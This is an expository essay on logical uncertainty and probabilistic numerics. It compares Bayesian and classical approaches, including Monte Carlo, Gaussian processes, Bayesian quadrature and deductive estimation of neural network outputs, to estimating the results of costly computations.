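# Why assign probabilities to the outputs of expensive computations

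## What it means to be uncertain about a computation

An expensive computation is a fully specified computation that takes so much time, money or hardware that someone has to decide whether to run it. Climate simulations are the standard example, and a long calculation in pure mathematics can be another. The code and the input together determine the output, so there is exactly one right answer before anyone runs the computation. Someone who can't run it, or hasn't yet decided to, doesn't know that answer and may have to act without it. Researchers in numerical mathematics, statistics, artificial intelligence and logic have proposed describing this ignorance with probabilities, for instance by saying that a simulation will report a figure near 50, give or take 20.

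The digits of π are a simple example. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), a single server took nearly 110 days to compute π to 314 trillion digits. The last of those digits was already fixed before the run, but a person asked to name it then could only have guessed. The digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ is too far out to compute. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, hold that a reasonable estimator with no further knowledge should answer "10%" when asked how likely that digit is to be a 7.

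### Missing knowledge and chance

Nothing about π is random, so that 10% describes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatory, after the Latin word for dice. In *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) ask whether it makes sense to put a probability distribution over the solution of a system of equations when every coefficient is known. They answer that it does, because probability theory does not depend on randomness and also covers ignorance.

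You can know a computer's program and still be uncertain about its output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways this can happen. The input may have come from a coin toss you didn't see, or you may know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it. Only the second kind of uncertainty can be resolved by thinking alone, without any new observation of the world. It is usually called logical uncertainty, which means uncertainty about what follows from facts you already have.

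People can learn the output of a computation without running it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, is a favourite example in this literature. In the online discussion of Soares and Fallenstein's *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* (2015), one reply describes a short program that searches for a proof of the hypothesis with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and prints either "proof found" or "no proof found". One of these outputs is logically impossible, but in 2015 nobody could tell which. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported that the community around the proof checker Lean confirmed a proof in November 2026. A proof that fits on a real computer has far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, so the search would end in "proof found" if it uses the same formal rules, though nobody could have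 run it to find out.

*Applications of logical uncertainty*, an online essay by a writer who had worked on protein structure, points out that a protein's chain of atoms and the laws of physics together determine how it folds, but a precise simulation would never finish. Biologists therefore take X-ray or radio-wave measurements of the real molecule. The essay treats these experiments as a way to resolve uncertainty about a calculation. Its author hoped to use the unfinished calculation as a starting estimate and correct it with the measurements.

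A serious objection to all this comes from probability theory itself, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents it as follows. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since any statement implies a truth of arithmetic. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So a perfect reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, and cannot give φ a probability of 10%. Ordinary probability theory therefore assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what he knows.

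Logicians have responded by loosening the laws of probability for reasoners with limited time, and inductive coherence is one such proposal. Most practical work takes a simpler approach and models the program as a black box, with only its inputs and outputs visible. Nothing about the output can be deduced from a black box, so the laws of probability don't require any particular answer, and the usual mathematics applies unchanged. However, the model leaves out anything a careful reader could have learned from the code.

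### Prior, posterior and calibration

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner holds before taking account of some evidence, and a posterior is the set held afterwards. Here the evidence consists of the results of computations already done. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, work with a model that shows the step from one to the other. A program must judge an action that will either succeed or fail, and it can simulate the action as often as it likes. The success rate is unknown, and the prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After r successes in n simulations, the expected success rate is

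(r + 1) / (n + 2).

With no simulations, the estimated probability of success is one half. After seven successes in ten simulations, it is 8/12, or about 0.67, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.13. After seventy successes in a hundred, it is about 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.045.

This is a small instance of the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by averaging the results of random samples or simulations. Its error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The result of each simulation depends on chance, but the success rate that the simulations estimate is a fixed property of the program, so uncertainty about that rate comes from ignorance.

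The minimum test of a method for assigning probabilities is calibration. A method is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, of all the events to which it gives a 10% probability, about one in ten should happen. A single output can't show whether a method is calibrated, because each event either happens or doesn't. Calibration is a property of a method over a specified class of problems, and the choice of class matters a good deal. If the forecasts are normal distributions (bell curves), calibration implies that about 68% of outputs fall within one standard deviation of the forecast mean and about 95% within two.

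A person can also be calibrated while knowing very little. Someone who assigns a 10% probability to each distant digit of π being a 7 is calibrated, but has learned nothing about any particular digit. A person who computes the digits and answers 0% or 100% is also calibrated and knows far more about them.

### Gaussian processes

A success rate is a single number, but most programs that require a lot of computing have adjustable settings that affect their output. An engineer may have run a simulation at a few settings and want to predict its output at the others. The common tool for this is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. It is specified by a mean function and a covariance function. The mean function m(x) is the best guess of the output at setting x before any runs. The covariance function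 k(x, x′) measures how strongly the outputs at two settings vary together, and it usually decreases as the settings move apart.

Suppose that runs at settings X = (x₁, …, xₙ) have returned outputs y = (y₁, …, yₙ), each with observation noise of variance σ². Rainforth, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization for Probabilistic Programs*, give the standard update. The new mean is

m(x) + k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ (y − m(X)),

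and the new variance is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x).

Here k(X, X) is the table of covariances among the settings already run, k(x, X) is the row of covariances between those settings and the new one, and I is the identity matrix. The mean moves by a weighted sum of y − m(X), the differences between the observed outputs and their prior means, with more weight on runs that resemble the new setting. The variance falls more when those runs have more in common with the new setting. For a deterministic program that returns its exact answer, σ² is zero.

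With only one earlier run, the matrices reduce to single numbers. Suppose the prior mean is 35 and the prior standard deviation is 25 at every setting, and neighbouring settings have a correlation of 0.6. The variance is then 625 and the covariance between neighbours is 375. If a run at one setting returns 60, which is 25 more than expected, the mean at a neighbouring setting becomes 35 + (375/625) × 25 = 50. The variance there falls to 625 − 375²/625 = 400, so the standard deviation is 20. This calculation is one way to get the estimate "near 50, give or take 20" for a simulation that nobody has run.

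The outputs y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, so once the covariance function is fixed, the stated uncertainty depends only on where the runs were made, however surprising their results. A modeller who had assumed a correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.6 would have reported a standard deviation of about 10 from the same data. If the real program is rougher than the covariance function implies, the forecasts will be overconfident. Hennig and colleagues show this for integrals, where a prior suited to a jagged function gave well-calibrated error estimates, but one suited to a smooth function gave estimates that were much too small. Modellers can and do re-estimate the covariance function from the data, though this takes more computation.

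### What a wrong standard deviation costs

An overconfident forecast does harm when someone has to decide whether to run an expensive computation. Suppose a reasoner must choose between two options. Option A pays 60 for certain. Option B pays whatever an expensive simulation would output, and her belief about that output is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation s. She can choose immediately or run the simulation first.

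Without the run, she takes A and receives 60, because 60 is more than the 50 she expects from the other option. With the run, she sees the report and takes whichever option is larger. The run therefore helps only when the report exceeds 60, and the gain is the excess over 60. The expected gain from running first, before subtracting the cost of the run, is the expected value of that excess.

To calculate it, write the report as 50 + su, where u is a standard normal variable with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ. The report exceeds 60 exactly when u exceeds z = 10/s, and the excess is then s(u − z). So the gain is s times the integral of (u − z)φ(u) from z to infinity. Because the derivative of φ(u) is −uφ(u), the part with uφ(u) integrates to φ(z). The remaining part is z times the probability that u exceeds z, which is 1 − Φ(z). Hence

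gain = s[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = 10/s.

| Standard deviation s | z | Chance that the report exceeds 60 | Gain from running first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 16% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 31% | 3.96 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 40% | 11.45 |

The mean is 50 in every row, and B looks worse than A if we compare only the means. The run is valuable only because of the spread around that mean.

Suppose the calibrated standard deviation is 20, meaning that over many problems of this kind the reports scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 20. An overconfident reasoner who states 10 expects about 68% of reports to fall between 40 and 60, but only 38% do. Offered the run at a cost of 2, she values it at 0.83 and declines. The run is actually worth 3.96, so she forgoes an average gain of 1.96. An underconfident reasoner who states 40 is offered the run at a cost of 6. He values it at 11.45 and buys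 it, losing 2.04 on average. Both reasoners have the right mean, but each ends up about 2 worse off on average than a calibrated reasoner given the same offer.

Miscalibration does no damage at other prices. If the run costs 0.50, all three reasoners buy it, and if it costs 15, none of them does. The overconfident reasoner makes the wrong choice only when the cost is between 0.83 and 3.96, and she can lose at most about 3.1. The underconfident reasoner makes the wrong choice when the cost is between 3.96 and 11.45, and the loss can approach 7.5. In this example, both are wrong by a factor of two, but the reasoner whose error bars are too wide can lose more, even though people tend to think of that as the safe mistake.

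The gain is a special case of what decision theorists call the value of perfect information, which is how much higher the expected payoff is if you choose the best option once everything is known rather than the option that looks best now. Hay and colleagues use it to bound how many computations an ideal reasoner should expect to perform. The example assumes that one run reveals the payoff exactly, but most simulations reveal less and so are worth less.

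### Three lines of work

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Inductive Coherence*, named three lines of work as signs of a recent interest in assigning probabilities to the outputs of computations that are too expensive to run. They pointed to the call by Hennig, Osborne and Girolami for numerical methods that are uncertain about their own calculations, to a 2011 report by Nicholas Hay and Stuart Russell on choosing which Monte Carlo simulations to run, and to an early version of the work by Rainforth and colleagues on estimating the variables of probabilistic programs. (A probabilistic program defines a probability model by drawing random values and conditioning on data.)

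The papers differ in what they treat as uncertain. For Hennig and his co-authors, it is the exact solution of a well-posed mathematical problem, such as an integral, when the algorithm has computed only finitely many function values. For Hay and Russell, it is how good each available action is, and therefore whether one more simulation would change the choice. For Rainforth and colleagues, it is how well the program's model accounts for the data at untried settings of its variables, where even a single trial takes a lot of computation and returns a noisy estimate.

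These uses require probabilities to be accurate in different ways. A numerical method whose result feeds into another algorithm has to get the size of its error right, because the next algorithm will use the stated figure without correcting it. A program that picks simulations can tolerate a wrong figure as long as it still picks the same ones and stops at the same point, just as the miscalibrated reasoners lost nothing when the run cost 0.50. A search for the best setting ranks the settings it might try next by their means and spreads, so it depends more on how these compare across settings than on whether each is accurate.

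## The view that error bounds and random sampling are enough

Numerical analysts controlled calculation errors long before anyone proposed assigning probabilities to the answers. A defender of their methods can argue that when the program and its input are fixed, there is nothing for a probability to describe. On this view, the user needs a bound on the error, which a mathematician can often prove. If no bound can be proved, the user can draw random samples, and the probabilities then describe the samples rather than the answer.

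### Limits without probability

The trapezoid rule, for example, estimates the area under a curve f between 0 and 1 by splitting the range into N equal strips, joining neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines and adding up the areas underneath. If the second derivative of f, which measures how sharply the curve bends, never exceeds M in size, the error is at most M/(12N²). For f(x) = exp(−x²), M is 2, so 20 strips guarantee an error of at most 0.00042. The actual error is 0.00015. The bound is usually larger than the actual error because it has to cover the worst case among all curves whose second derivative stays within M.

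Computing the error bound requires someone to supply M. A program can instead estimate its error as it runs, typically by repeating the work at a finer resolution. For the same curve, 10 strips give 0.74621 and 20 strips give 0.74667. Doubling the strips divides this rule's error by about four, so the remaining error should be about a third of the change between the two results, or 0.00015, which matches the true error. But the estimate can fail completely. The function f(x) = sin²(20πx) is zero at every grid point for both 10 and 20 strips, so both results and the estimated error are 0, while the true area is one half.

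Interval arithmetic produces a range guaranteed to contain the answer, and it needs no M. The computer replaces every number with a range that certainly contains it, then calculates with the ranges. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], the difference is [a − d, b − c], and the product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. The computer rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so rounding can't push the true value outside the range.

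The enclosure can be much too wide. When x is between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25, but the rules give [0, 1] because they treat the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Splitting the range of x in half and applying the rules to each half narrows the result to [0, 0.5], and using quarters narrows it to [0, 0.375]. With 30 inputs, halving every range once produces more than a billion pieces.

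Interval arithmetic also executes the whole program, so it saves work only when one pass covers many inputs. Suppose one pass shows that a simulation's output lies between 20 and 55 for every setting an engineer could choose. If she wants a high output and an alternative is certain to yield 60, she can choose the alternative without running the simulation or assigning probabilities. If the bounds were 20 and 80, she couldn't decide from them alone, because they don't show which values in that range are more plausible.

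### Probabilities that come from the draws

Guaranteed bounds are rarely tight for a complicated program with hundreds of inputs, so people turn to Monte Carlo. If a program's outputs on randomly drawn inputs have standard deviation σ, the average of n of them has a standard error of σ/√n. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains that two theorems support the method. By the law of large numbers, the average approaches the true mean as n grows, but users can't work out from this theorem alone how many samples are enough. The central limit theorem lets them estimate that, because for large n the error is roughly normal, with the standard error as its standard deviation.

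For the curve exp(−x²), σ is about 0.20, so the fourfold cost of halving the error works out as follows.

| Samples | Standard error | Margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.052 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 6,400 | 0.0025 | 0.0065 |

The trapezoid rule reached an error of 0.00015 with 21 evaluations, and Monte Carlo would need about 1.7 million to get its standard error that low. With more inputs, Monte Carlo has the advantage. A grid with 21 points along each of ten inputs has about 17 trillion points, whereas Monte Carlo's error shrinks at the same square-root rate in any number of dimensions. Caflisch, in *Monte Carlo and quasi-Monte Carlo methods*, calls the method "very robust but also slow". *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference* (2025) stresses that its speed depends on σ, and so on how well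 the sampling distribution matches the function.

Random sampling requires something to average over. A climate model's average output over many starting conditions has a Monte Carlo standard error, but the output of a single run does not, and neither does a distant digit of π. For these, classical methods provide only error bounds.

### Owen's defence of the classical methods

Owen's *Comment* (2019) replies to a proposal to estimate integrals with Gaussian processes. He welcomes probabilistic methods but thinks they will find it hard to improve on existing methods of integration, because of what he calls the "unreasonable effectiveness" of those methods. Random sampling provides a margin of error from the same sample as the estimate, and that margin is more reliable than the estimate itself. With n samples, the error in the estimate is of order 1/√n, but the true coverage of a 99% interval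 differs from 99% only by order 1/n.

Owen considers the objection that Monte Carlo also treats something deterministic as random, since computers generate "random" numbers with fixed formulas. He answers that researchers have tested these generators for decades. A flaw that made the news in 1992 caused an error of about 0.0005 in a quantity near 1.5, and generators have improved since. Bayesian error bars for integrals had no comparable set of tests when he wrote. He adds that people choose a Gaussian process for these error bars largely because it is familiar and easy to compute with, so the resulting probability "is not anybody's belief".

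Owen also objects to how much computation the Gaussian process update takes. It has to solve equations involving an n × n table of covariances, which takes on the order of n³ operations. In Owen's illustration, a simple rule could use 2,048 points in the time a Gaussian process needs for about 127. Sixteen times as many samples cut the Monte Carlo error by a factor of four, so the Gaussian process has to be four times as accurate on equal samples to match it. This disadvantage grows with n, although Owen notes that special choices of points and covariance function can reduce the number of operations to about n log n.

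Owen is much less enthusiastic about worst-case bounds. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace random points with evenly spread ones, and their standard error bound is the unevenness of the points multiplied by the total variation of the function. The unevenness is extremely hard to compute, and the variation is harder to find than the integral. Owen calls the bound "a product of two unknowns". It explains why evenly spread points do well, but nobody can use it to quantify the error. To estimate the error, users randomise the points, repeat the calculation several times and look at the scatter of the results.

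Owen also lists cases where classical methods are weak. Some functions in engineering and climate modelling take so long to evaluate that the n³ algebra hardly matters. If each run takes a day, the algebra for 20 runs takes a fraction of a second. Sampling can also miss rare events. If a program returns 1 for one input in a million and 0 otherwise, a sample of 10,000 will be all zeros about 99% of the time, and the computed standard error will then be exactly zero. For functions with infinite variance, the usual standard error has no meaning.

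The first of these concessions covers nearly every expensive computation. Owen's argument about computing time is strong against people who use Gaussian processes on functions that are quick to evaluate, but weak when each run takes long enough that someone has to decide whether to do it. When the Gaussian process fits well, he suggests integrating the fitted function exactly and using random sampling to estimate the remaining difference from the true integral, so that the margin of error still comes from random draws.

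### Unknown constants, and errors that have to travel

Hennig and colleagues had two complaints about classical error analysis. One was that it generally yields convergence rates, which bound the error only up to an unknown constant. Knowing that an error shrinks at least as fast as C/N doesn't help much if you don't know C. The complaint is fair for much of the theory, and Owen's "two unknowns" supports it. It doesn't apply to interval arithmetic, or to the trapezoid rule when someone can bound the second derivative, as in the example that gave 0.00042.

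Their own alternative has a version of the same problem. They show that the trapezoid estimate is also the mean of a Gaussian process posterior (Bayesian quadrature), and that a family of such posteriors shares this mean but differs in spread. Each member of the family corresponds to a value of the unknown constant, so someone still has to choose one. The advantage is that statistical methods can estimate the constant from function values already computed, though the estimate may be wrong.

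The other complaint is that error estimates made at run time are informal. For example, an optimiser may stop when the slope is nearly zero, but the size of the slope isn't a variance, so the next algorithm in a chain can't use it. This complaint applies to stopping rules, but not to enclosures, which are built to feed into further calculations, or to Monte Carlo standard errors, which statisticians routinely carry through to a final result.

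Enclosures can become very loose when they are combined, however. If 100 quantities are each known to within 1, their sum is guaranteed only to within 100. If the errors are independent and evenly spread over their ranges, the sum's error has a standard deviation of only 5.8, and the sum is within 11.3 of the truth about 95% of the time. This 95% bound is almost nine times tighter than the guaranteed one, but it depends on assuming independence. Errors that share a cause can all have the same sign, and then the guaranteed bound is the right one.

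### O'Hagan's objection to random sampling

In 1987 the statistician Anthony O'Hagan published a short paper, *Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound*. Bayesian statisticians were coming to depend on numerical integration, and he thought that using Monte Carlo for it violated their own principles. Rasmussen and Ghahramani set out his two objections in *Bayesian Monte Carlo*.

The estimate depends on the sampling scheme as well as the function. Suppose a user wants the average of x² between 0 and 1, which is 1/3, and her samples are 0.25 and 0.8. If she drew them uniformly, she averages 0.0625 and 0.64 and gets 0.35. If she drew them from a distribution with density 2x, which favours large values, she has to correct for this by dividing each output by the density at that point, and she gets 0.26. She has the same points and outputs in both cases, so she has learned the same things about the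 function.

The estimate also doesn't take into account where the samples fell. If a third uniform draw landed on 0.8 again, the average would rise to 0.45, although she would have learned nothing new. Exact repeats are unlikely, but near-repeats are common, and plain Monte Carlo gives each one full weight.

These objections show that Monte Carlo wastes information. Rasmussen and Ghahramani measured the waste on a smooth function of one variable. Beyond about ten samples, their Gaussian process estimate improved much faster than the plain average. It also beat classical importance sampling, the reweighting in the example above, even with the best possible sampling distribution. With very few samples, the Gaussian process estimate was sometimes very poor, because the sampled values looked like those of a smoother function and the method reported a wrong answer with a tiny error bar. Plain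 Monte Carlo makes no assumption about smoothness, and a defender would say that it has to waste some information to avoid one.

O'Hagan's argument can also be used against Bayesians. He wants the reasoner to treat the sample points as known because she can see them. Owen points out that she can also see the function, since it is a piece of code. Once both are fixed, the error is a definite number and nothing is random. A Bayesian can answer this only by saying that having the code isn't the same as knowing the function's values, which means accepting uncertainty about the results of a known calculation. I think O'Hagan's argument therefore assumes logical uncertainty and can't independently support it.

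### A calculation that beats sampling

A newer alternative to sampling uses no prior over the answer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers, where n is the network's width, by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero. The researchers drew the weights at random, fixed them, and estimated the network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

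Their algorithm puts no inputs through the network. It tracks a summary of how the values in each layer vary across all inputs. In a simple version, the summary consists of the means μ and the covariance matrix Σ:

1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. Multiplying by a weight table W changes the means to Wμ and the covariances to WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
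3. For the replacement of negative values, the algorithm treats each value as normal. If it has mean m and standard deviation s, its new mean is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s). A similar formula gives the new variance, and the covariance of two values shrinks by the product of their chances of being positive.
4. After the last layer, the means are the estimate.

Values in a wide network are close to normally distributed because each is the sum of many small contributions. More elaborate versions also track higher cumulants, which measure departures from the normal shape. When they track cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error, their best method needs only about 1/n as many operations as Monte Carlo.

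They tested the methods on networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the right answers. They gave Monte Carlo the same number of arithmetic operations as the methods, over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The best versions beat Monte Carlo by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain sampling only by a factor of 1 to 10. The method also did well on rare events, where Owen had conceded that sampling is weak. With a computing budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, its relative error stayed under 30% for events with probabilities near 1 in 570,000, which would almost never appear in a sample of that size.

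The advantage disappears in deep or narrow networks. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions fell behind sampling, whose error doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. The guarantees hold only on average over random weights, and trained weights are far from random. The comparison also counts operations rather than time, and the existing code spends most of its time on steps that account for few of the operations. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on the methods, starting with eight hidden layers, and acknowledged that they "break down as the depth grows".

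### Can deduction always match sampling?

The researchers work at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. They suspect that the result is one case of a general rule, which the center's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for any network and any number of samples, some deductive estimator, given a short explanation of the network's structure, can do at least as well as the sample average in about the same time. The explanation can be at most a constant factor longer than the list of the network's weights.

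"Deductive" has no formal definition here, but an example shows what it means. Suppose an estimator starts with a justified estimate of 0 for the average output, then checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would give an average of about 1. A deductive estimator counts those hundred inputs as 1 but keeps its old estimate for the rest, because nothing in the structure has linked them to the hundred, and it revises that estimate only if the explanation gives a reason to.

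The argument for the conjecture is that a discrepancy too large for chance must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might seem likely to output 1 half the time but actually do so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 samples. If the cause is inputs shared by several parts of the circuit, the explanation can include that fact. If only ten of the bits matter, the explanation can list them, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

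This makes the conjecture plausible, but an explanation may exist and still be very hard to find. The Alignment Research Center therefore also proposes a stronger version, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of computation. The successes so far mostly concern random objects, where treating the parts as independent is nearly correct. For trained networks, which are the important case, the group reports only partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer. Sampling remains the default for programs nobody understands, for now, because it works without an explanation.

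### Errors that an estimator should not foresee

An estimator that reasons from partial arguments offers neither a proof nor a random sample, so it needs some other standard of good behaviour. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that it should not be able to predict its own errors. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before any digits are computed, each is estimated at 4.5, the average of the digits 0 to 9, so the estimate for the sum is 90. Computing the first digit, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5. Once all twenty digits are computed, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

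Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. If Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, the requirement is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator's best guess at its later estimate should be its present estimate. If it expects the digits to bring its answer down to 85, it should already answer 85. A second condition is that it must expect its errors to be uncorrelated with its other estimates, because it could use any correlation to correct its answers.

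Bayesian expectations obey the first rule automatically, so a programme that set out to replace sampling with deduction has adopted a law of probability. But the rule covers only averages, and an estimator could satisfy it without ever stating a spread. An estimator could also satisfy it artificially, through a special instruction for questions about its own estimates. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider an external test, which requires the errors to average zero, and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors, over a specified class of problems. Passing this test can take a lot of computation. For one problem, the expected product of jointly normal variables, they prove that computing a linear estimator that passes is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. A fast estimator may therefore make errors that a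 slower one could have predicted.

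## The view that computing is a form of statistical inference

Statisticians estimate unknown quantities from limited data and give a margin of error. Researchers in probabilistic numerics treat calculations the same way, with the exact answer as the unknown quantity and the numbers computed so far as the data. A probabilistic numerical method starts with a prior over possible answers, updates it with each computed number and returns a posterior. The posterior mean is the estimate, and the posterior standard deviation is the stated error.

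Hennig and colleagues build every probabilistic numerical method from a prior, a likelihood that relates the computed numbers to the unknown answer, and a rule for choosing the next computation. The likelihood is usually simple, because a computer evaluates a function exactly, apart from rounding. The uncertainty then comes entirely from computations not yet done.

A method that treats computing as statistical inference can assign probabilities to a result before the calculation finishes, but these are rarely informative until the method has done part of the calculation.

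### From Poincaré to the 2015 call

In his 1896 textbook on probability, Henri Poincaré considered the sixth decimal of a number in a table of logarithms. He assigned a probability of 1/10 to that digit being a 6, although anyone could calculate it. He said the same of interpolation and the standard ways of estimating integrals. *The Uncertain Nature of Computation*, the introduction to a 2022 textbook by Hennig, Osborne and Hans Kersting, quotes this passage and describes what followed. Most mathematicians were uncomfortable with uncertainty about a fully determined number and preferred to state assumptions as strictly true and prove that a method converges under them.

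A few researchers kept working on the probabilistic idea. Albert Sul'din took it up in Russia in 1959, and Mike Larkin introduced it to English-speaking readers in 1972. The statistician Persi Diaconis published *Bayesian Numerical Analysis* in 1988, and O'Hagan published *Bayes–Hermite Quadrature* in 1991, four years after his attack on Monte Carlo. Few computer scientists learned of this work. Hennig and Osborne thought the subject was largely unexplored when they helped to organise a workshop on it in 2012, until Diaconis came to speak and told them about the earlier work. They had called the workshop "Probabilistic Numerics", and the field kept the name. They published their call with Girolami in 2015.

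### A normal distribution for an integral

Bayesian quadrature is the oldest and simplest of these methods ("quadrature" is an old word for computing integrals). Let F be the integral of a function f from 0 to 1. The derivation has four steps:

1. Give f a Gaussian process prior with mean 0 and covariance function k(x, x′).
2. An integral is a limit of weighted sums of function values, and weighted sums of jointly normal quantities are normal. Under the prior, F is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance V = ∬ k(x, x′) dx dx′. Its covariance with the value of f at a point xᵢ is zᵢ = ∫ k(x, xᵢ) dx.
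3. Evaluate f at the points X = (x₁, …, xₙ) and call the results y.
4. Condition F on y. The posterior for F is normal with

mean z K⁻¹ y and variance V − z K⁻¹ zᵀ,

where K = k(X, X) and z is the row of covariances zᵢ. The mean is a weighted sum of the function values, which is also the form of a classical integration rule. Neither the weights nor the variance depends on y.

Inferring an integral from values of the integrand can give the trapezoid rule if the prior on the integrand is a Wiener process, the standard model of Brownian motion. The process starts at 0. Its change over a stretch of length h is normal with mean 0 and variance θ²h, where θ sets the scale, and its changes over separate stretches are independent. Its covariance function is k(x, x′) = θ² min(x, x′).

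With a single evaluation at x = 1 and θ = 1, V is 1/3, z is 1/2 and K is 1. The posterior mean is therefore f(1)/2, and the variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The mean is the area under a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to f(1) at x = 1, which is what the trapezoid rule gives with one strip.

The same thing happens in every strip when there are more points. Because separate changes are independent, once you know f at both ends of a strip, values outside the strip add no information about what happens inside it. The posterior mean between the ends is a straight line, and the area of a strip of width h has variance θ²h³/12. Adding up N equal strips of width 1/N gives

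mean = the trapezoid estimate, standard deviation = θ/(N√12).

Sul'din found in 1959 that the trapezoid rule has the smallest average squared error under a Wiener process prior on the integrand. Schools teach the rule without mentioning probability, but it gives the best estimate of the integral for someone who holds that prior.

### Is the stated error any good?

The function f(x) = x² is an easy test because its integral is exactly 1/3 and it starts at 0, as the prior requires. The trapezoid rule with ten strips gives 0.335, which is too high by 0.00167. With θ = 1, the stated standard deviation is 0.0289, about 17 times the actual error.

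Setting θ to 1 was arbitrary, however. Maximum likelihood estimation sets θ to the value that makes the observed function values most probable. For a Wiener process, θ² is then the average of (change in f)²/h over the strips. Over the i-th strip, x² changes by (2i − 1)/100. The squares of the ten changes add up to 0.133, and dividing by h = 0.1 and by the ten strips gives θ² = 0.133, or θ = 0.365. The standard deviation falls to about 0.0105, which is still six times the error, and this ratio grows as strips are added.

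| Strips | Actual error | Stated standard deviation, θ = 1 | Stated standard deviation, θ fitted | Fitted value divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00167 | 0.0289 | 0.0105 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.000104 | 0.00722 | 0.00132 | 13 |
| 160 | 0.0000065 | 0.00180 | 0.000165 | 25 |

Using four times as many strips divides the error by 16 but the fitted standard deviation only by about 8. With N strips, the error is 1/(6N²) and the fitted standard deviation is close to 1/(3N^1.5), so the standard deviation is about 2√N times the error.

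The prior is wrong about smoothness. A Wiener process is jagged at every scale, whereas x² looks straighter the closer you look. Fitting θ changes the size of the assumed wiggles but can't remove them. A user could spot the mismatch from the fitted values, because θ drops from 0.365 to 0.183 to 0.091 as the strips get finer. For a real Wiener process, θ would settle near one value.

Hennig and colleagues saw the same pattern when they integrated exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), another smooth function, with a prior similar to the Wiener process. A prior over very smooth functions gave a faster estimate, and its stated error shrank at a rate closer to that of the real error. They also point out that the computer holds the source code of the function it is integrating, an advantage experimental scientists rarely have. A program could read the code to check how many times the function is differentiable,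 then choose a prior to match.

*The Uncertain Nature of Computation* acknowledges that this advice has a limit. A prior that includes everything known about a problem usually makes each update require more computation, so designers often settle for a cruder one. This supports part of Owen's point that such a probability is nobody's belief. A defender can reply that the cruder prior should still be judged by how well the method performs, and for x² it gives an excellent estimate with a poor error bar.

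### Linear systems stopped early

Many large calculations reduce to finding a list of numbers v that satisfies the linear system Kv = r, where K is a known n × n table and r is a known list. Solving the system exactly takes on the order of n³ operations. Iterative solvers repeatedly multiply K by a list of numbers, which takes about n² operations each time, and users can stop them at any point. Researchers in probabilistic numerics study what a stopped run implies about the exact v.

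Gaussian process regression is a natural test case because its own update contains such a system. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, separate two sources of doubt about a prediction. Mathematical uncertainty comes from having limited data, and would remain even with unlimited computing. Computational uncertainty comes from stopping the solver early. Their method treats v as unknown. At each step it chooses a set of weights s on the data points, computes one weighted sum of the part of the data not yet explained, and conditions on the result. If S is the table of all weights used so far, the combined variance at a new setting x is

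k(x, x) − k(x, X) S (Sᵀ K̂ S)⁻¹ Sᵀ k(X, x), with K̂ = k(X, X) + σ²I.

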